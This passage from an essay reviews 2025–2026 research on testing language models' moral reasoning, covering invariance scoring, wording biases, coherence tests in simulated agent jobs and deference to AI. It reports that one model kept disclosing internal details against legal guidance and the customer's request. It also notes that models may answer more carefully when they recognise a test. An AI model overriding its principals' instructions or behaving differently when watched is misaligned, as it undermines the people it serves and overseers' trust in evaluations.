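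For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and added professional philosophers to the comparison. Several models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score implies that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning. The reversal supports this, but the new scenarios contained more irrelevant details and were less familiar than the old ones. Models might have done worse because of these details, or because they could no longer draw on published discussions of the cases. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by adding irrelevant details to the old vignettes and removing them from the new ones.

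### Invariance instead of right answers

Human raters are expensive, and the ratings they submit may come from language models. One study estimated that language models contributed to as many as 45% of the responses to an online survey. Using one model to grade another is cheaper, but the grader must itself be morally sensitive, and the test is meant to find out whether models are. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) compares this to having students mark each other's homework.

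The method they published in July 2026 needs no grader:

1. Ask a model to list the morally relevant features of a case.
2. Add material that shouldn't matter, and ask again.
3. Use a fixed program to turn the items on both lists into strings of numbers that are close together when the items have similar meanings.
4. Match each item with the most similar item on the other list, and average the similarities. The highest possible score is 1.
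5. Compare the result with a floor, the typical similarity between the model's answers to unrelated cases.

The test covered 1,000 cases about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The added material was a sad, neutral or happy story, some irrelevant details, or an unrelated conversation. The eight models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Their average similarity scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, well above floors of 0.57 to 0.69. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below the average floor of 0.61 in several conditions, so the method can detect at least some failures.

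The added material often changed how many features a model listed. Kilov and colleagues think this mostly reflects how finely the models divided up the same content, but they can't rule out that some moral content changed too. A high average score could hide such a change. Suppose a model lists five features of the liver case, and when a sad story is added, it repeats four of them word for word but omits Tom's imminent death. If the closest match for the missing feature scores 0.6, the average is (4 × 1 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.92. That is higher than any of the eight models' averages, even though the model omitted the main reason to give Tom the liver.

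Perfect invariance wouldn't establish competence either. Kilov and colleagues note that a model that gave the same generic list for every case would pass. They answer this objection partly by citing earlier studies in which models did well on clean cases, but those studies relied on human judgments, so the method still depends indirectly on an answer key. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases from themes that Claude Opus 4.6 supplied, and the researchers then tested both models on them.

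The results look much better for models than the 2025 results, but it is hard to tell how much the models improved, because the later study both used newer models and compared each model with itself instead of with people.

### Wording, action and omission

Other researchers have tested whether rewording a question changes a model's verdict, as psychologists do with people. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another, and altered the labels in the text given to the model. Even very subtle changes could reverse conclusions about which lives a model preferred to save. Some errors by a small model, Llama 2 7B, came from failing to follow the instructions rather than from poor moral judgment. MINT Lab describes a study of 20 models in which the best ones gave the same answer to different formulations of a dilemma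 only 60 to 80% of the time.

In 2025, Cheung and colleagues compared people with models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models showed a stronger *omission bias* than people, favouring inaction over action in moral dilemmas. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether Helen should report a colleague and when asked whether she should keep quiet.

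The second bias is clearly a defect, because the two answers can't both be good advice. Omission bias is harder to assess. A consequentialist will count it as an error, but anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will expect a good judge to treat acts and omissions differently. If models and people weigh omissions differently, that doesn't show which of them is mistaken, unless people weigh omissions correctly.

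### Values and the application of norms

Many tests ask what a model cares about. In August 2026, Kierans and colleagues argued that such tests neglect a second question, whether the model can apply moral principles. They define the two problems roughly as follows:

- The *value problem* is to predict how a given population would distribute its judgments on a moral question.
- The *norm problem* is to take a moral theory and a question, and produce a judgment that follows from the theory's principles and the relevant features of the case.

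A model could solve either without solving the other. It might predict that most people would give Tom the liver but be unable to derive that verdict from any principle. Or it might reason flawlessly from a utilitarian principle to a verdict that most people reject.

Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers often treat a test of values as a test of norms. A questionnaire might show that a model gives great weight to harm without showing which norm it follows. A utilitarian would add up the harms to everyone, a Kantian would refuse to use anyone merely as a means, and a virtue ethicist would ask what a compassionate person would do. All three care about harm, but they can disagree about whether to push the man in Footbridge.

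Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. MINT Lab describes a study that gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete violations. The models' answers were consistent within each questionnaire, but their abstract values accounted for only 1 to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgments, compared with 17 to 38% for people. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

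The norm problem has an advantage that Kierans and colleagues don't emphasise. Researchers can sometimes check whether a verdict follows from a stated principle and stated facts without knowing which principle is true, because this is partly a matter of logic. If the principle is "Give the organ to whoever will live longest with it", the facts imply that Grace should have the liver, and a model that answers "Tom" has made a mistake. Checking is harder when the principle contains a phrase like "merely as a means", which takes judgment to apply. Even a perfect score wouldn't show which theory to use, since Kelly and McGrath's random killer could derive his verdicts without error.

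### Testing coherence first

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, proposed in September that researchers should first ask whether a model's behaviour follows any coherent policy at all. They set four conditions:

- *Verdict stability*: rewording a case without changing anything relevant doesn't change how often the model chooses an option.
- *Monotonicity*: as one relevant factor steadily increases, such as the amount of harm, the rate of choosing an option moves in one direction or stays the same.
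- *Decisiveness*: the model doesn't choose each option about half the time when the situation is the same.
- *Pareto viability*: the model chooses an option if everyone affected prefers it and every relevant authority permits it.

The researchers tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, a monitoring system finds a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a financial firm's assistant must decide whether to answer a customer's question about data policy or just link to the policy. In the third, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down as too expensive. Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and the researchers ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model. In further runs, they added information that made one option clearly better.

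The overall score for a scenario is the fourth root of the product of the model's scores on the four conditions. A model that scores 0.8 on every condition gets 0.8 overall, but a model that scores 0 on any condition gets 0. The last column below shows the largest difference between two wordings in how often a model chose the same option, with the stakes unchanged.

| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Average | Largest difference (percentage points) |
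|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
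| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

Rewording alone could thus take Claude Sonnet 4.6 from almost never choosing an option to almost always choosing it. The models failed in different ways. On data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently favoured disclosure and kept disclosing details even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link instead. GPT-5.4 handled the clear data policy cases perfectly but was erratic in the unclear ones. The models did best on monotonicity, where only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9.

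Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are not currently the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence from three scenarios, which the researchers designed so that both options were defensible. If both options are permissible, a model that switches between them isn't necessarily making a moral mistake, just as someone may choose either programme in the disease problem on a whim. But the customers could still complain if one got a direct answer and another got a link only because the instructions were worded differently, since the model would have treated them differently for no good reason.

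These results may seem to contradict the July study, in which irrelevant material hardly changed the features that models listed. Both studies tested GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Perhaps these models identify much the same considerations however a case is worded, but the wording affects which one determines their decision. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different cases and settings. Researchers could test it by asking models for both the relevant features and a decision in the same scenarios.

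### How testing a model differs from testing a person

Models are easier to retest than people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had to wait about a week before retesting their participants, who might otherwise have remembered their answers. A researcher can ask a model the same question 100 times in separate conversations, and its earlier answers won't affect the later ones.

Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to the hundred answers, though, because it requires independent judges, and repeated runs share every bias the model has. Taking the majority of the runs removes random variation, but if the model tends to answer "no", the majority will too.

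Different models are not fully independent either, because their developers train them on much of the same text, but they still disagree. In a study of over 10,000 Reddit dilemmas that MINT Lab describes, Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the narrator in 86.9%. The study's seven models combined came close to the human consensus. This may be because independent errors cancelled out, but opposite biases can cancel out too, and a shared source could still mislead all the models where the consensus is wrong. In Russo and colleagues' study, pooling the models narrowed the average gap only from 25 points to 22.

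A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite Reddit posts to remove the forum's characteristic language, then asked the same model three times whether each result seemed to come from that forum. Only 7.2% of the posts passed all three checks. The posts were more recent than the models' training data, so the model was recognising the type of question rather than remembering the answers. If a model responds more carefully to questions that look like tests, its scores will overstate how well it judges in ordinary use. People also behave better when watched, but a model's training data may include the questions and scoring methods that researchers use.

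The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and several of their developers have since released stronger ones. Later models may well score differently, but the same limits on what agreement, ratings and invariance can show will apply to them.

### When to defer to a machine

If a model judged better than Helen, she would have to decide what to do with its verdict. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls a system an *artificial epistemic authority* if it is in a much better position than its user to find the truth in some domain. *Preemptionism* is the view that the authority's output should replace the user's own reasons, because if the authority is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's opinion will make the result less accurate.

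Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, which treats the model's output as one weighty reason among others. Suppose we replace Helen's more reliable colleague in the earlier example with a model that is also right 90% of the time. When the model disagrees with her, she should be 90% confident in its verdict according to preemptionism, but 86% confident, as before, if she also counts her own view. She should follow the model either way, but on the total evidence view a strong enough reason of her own could change that.

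Lange worries that people will overestimate opaque systems with impressive records and assume that these have already considered everything the user knows. He also shares the worry that people who always defer will lose their own skill. He therefore proposes that users defer by default to a recognised authority, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
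2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, since they would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on that accuracy, and ways for users to notice when something has gone wrong. Some programs that read medical scans come close, because doctors can compare their diagnoses with biopsies and count the mistakes.

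The same approach works for part of Helen's question. A system could build up a record of accurately predicting how long patients live after a transplant, and she would then have good reason to defer to those predictions. But no medical test can show whether Tom's drinking should count against him, so the system has no measured accuracy on that question and therefore no validated domain. There is also evidence of recurring errors, at least in models whose verdicts depend on wording. Other models and thoughtful people will often disagree with the system, though without a record it is hard to say whether they are comparably reliable. Helen may also have learned something from Tom's wife that she didn't tell the system.

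No human adviser meets this standard either, so one could object that it is unfair to machines. Helen can't cite a measured truth ratio to justify deferring to either kind of adviser, but she can still use what each tells her. A model may mention a consideration that the committee missed, and she can assess it herself without trusting the model's verdict.

She can also run a small invariance test by describing the patients in the opposite order, removing their names, and asking both "Should Grace have it?" and "Should Tom have it?" If the verdict changes, she should give it little weight. If it stays the same, she has ruled out a few sources of error, but a model that always favoured the sober patient, rightly or wrongly, would also pass.
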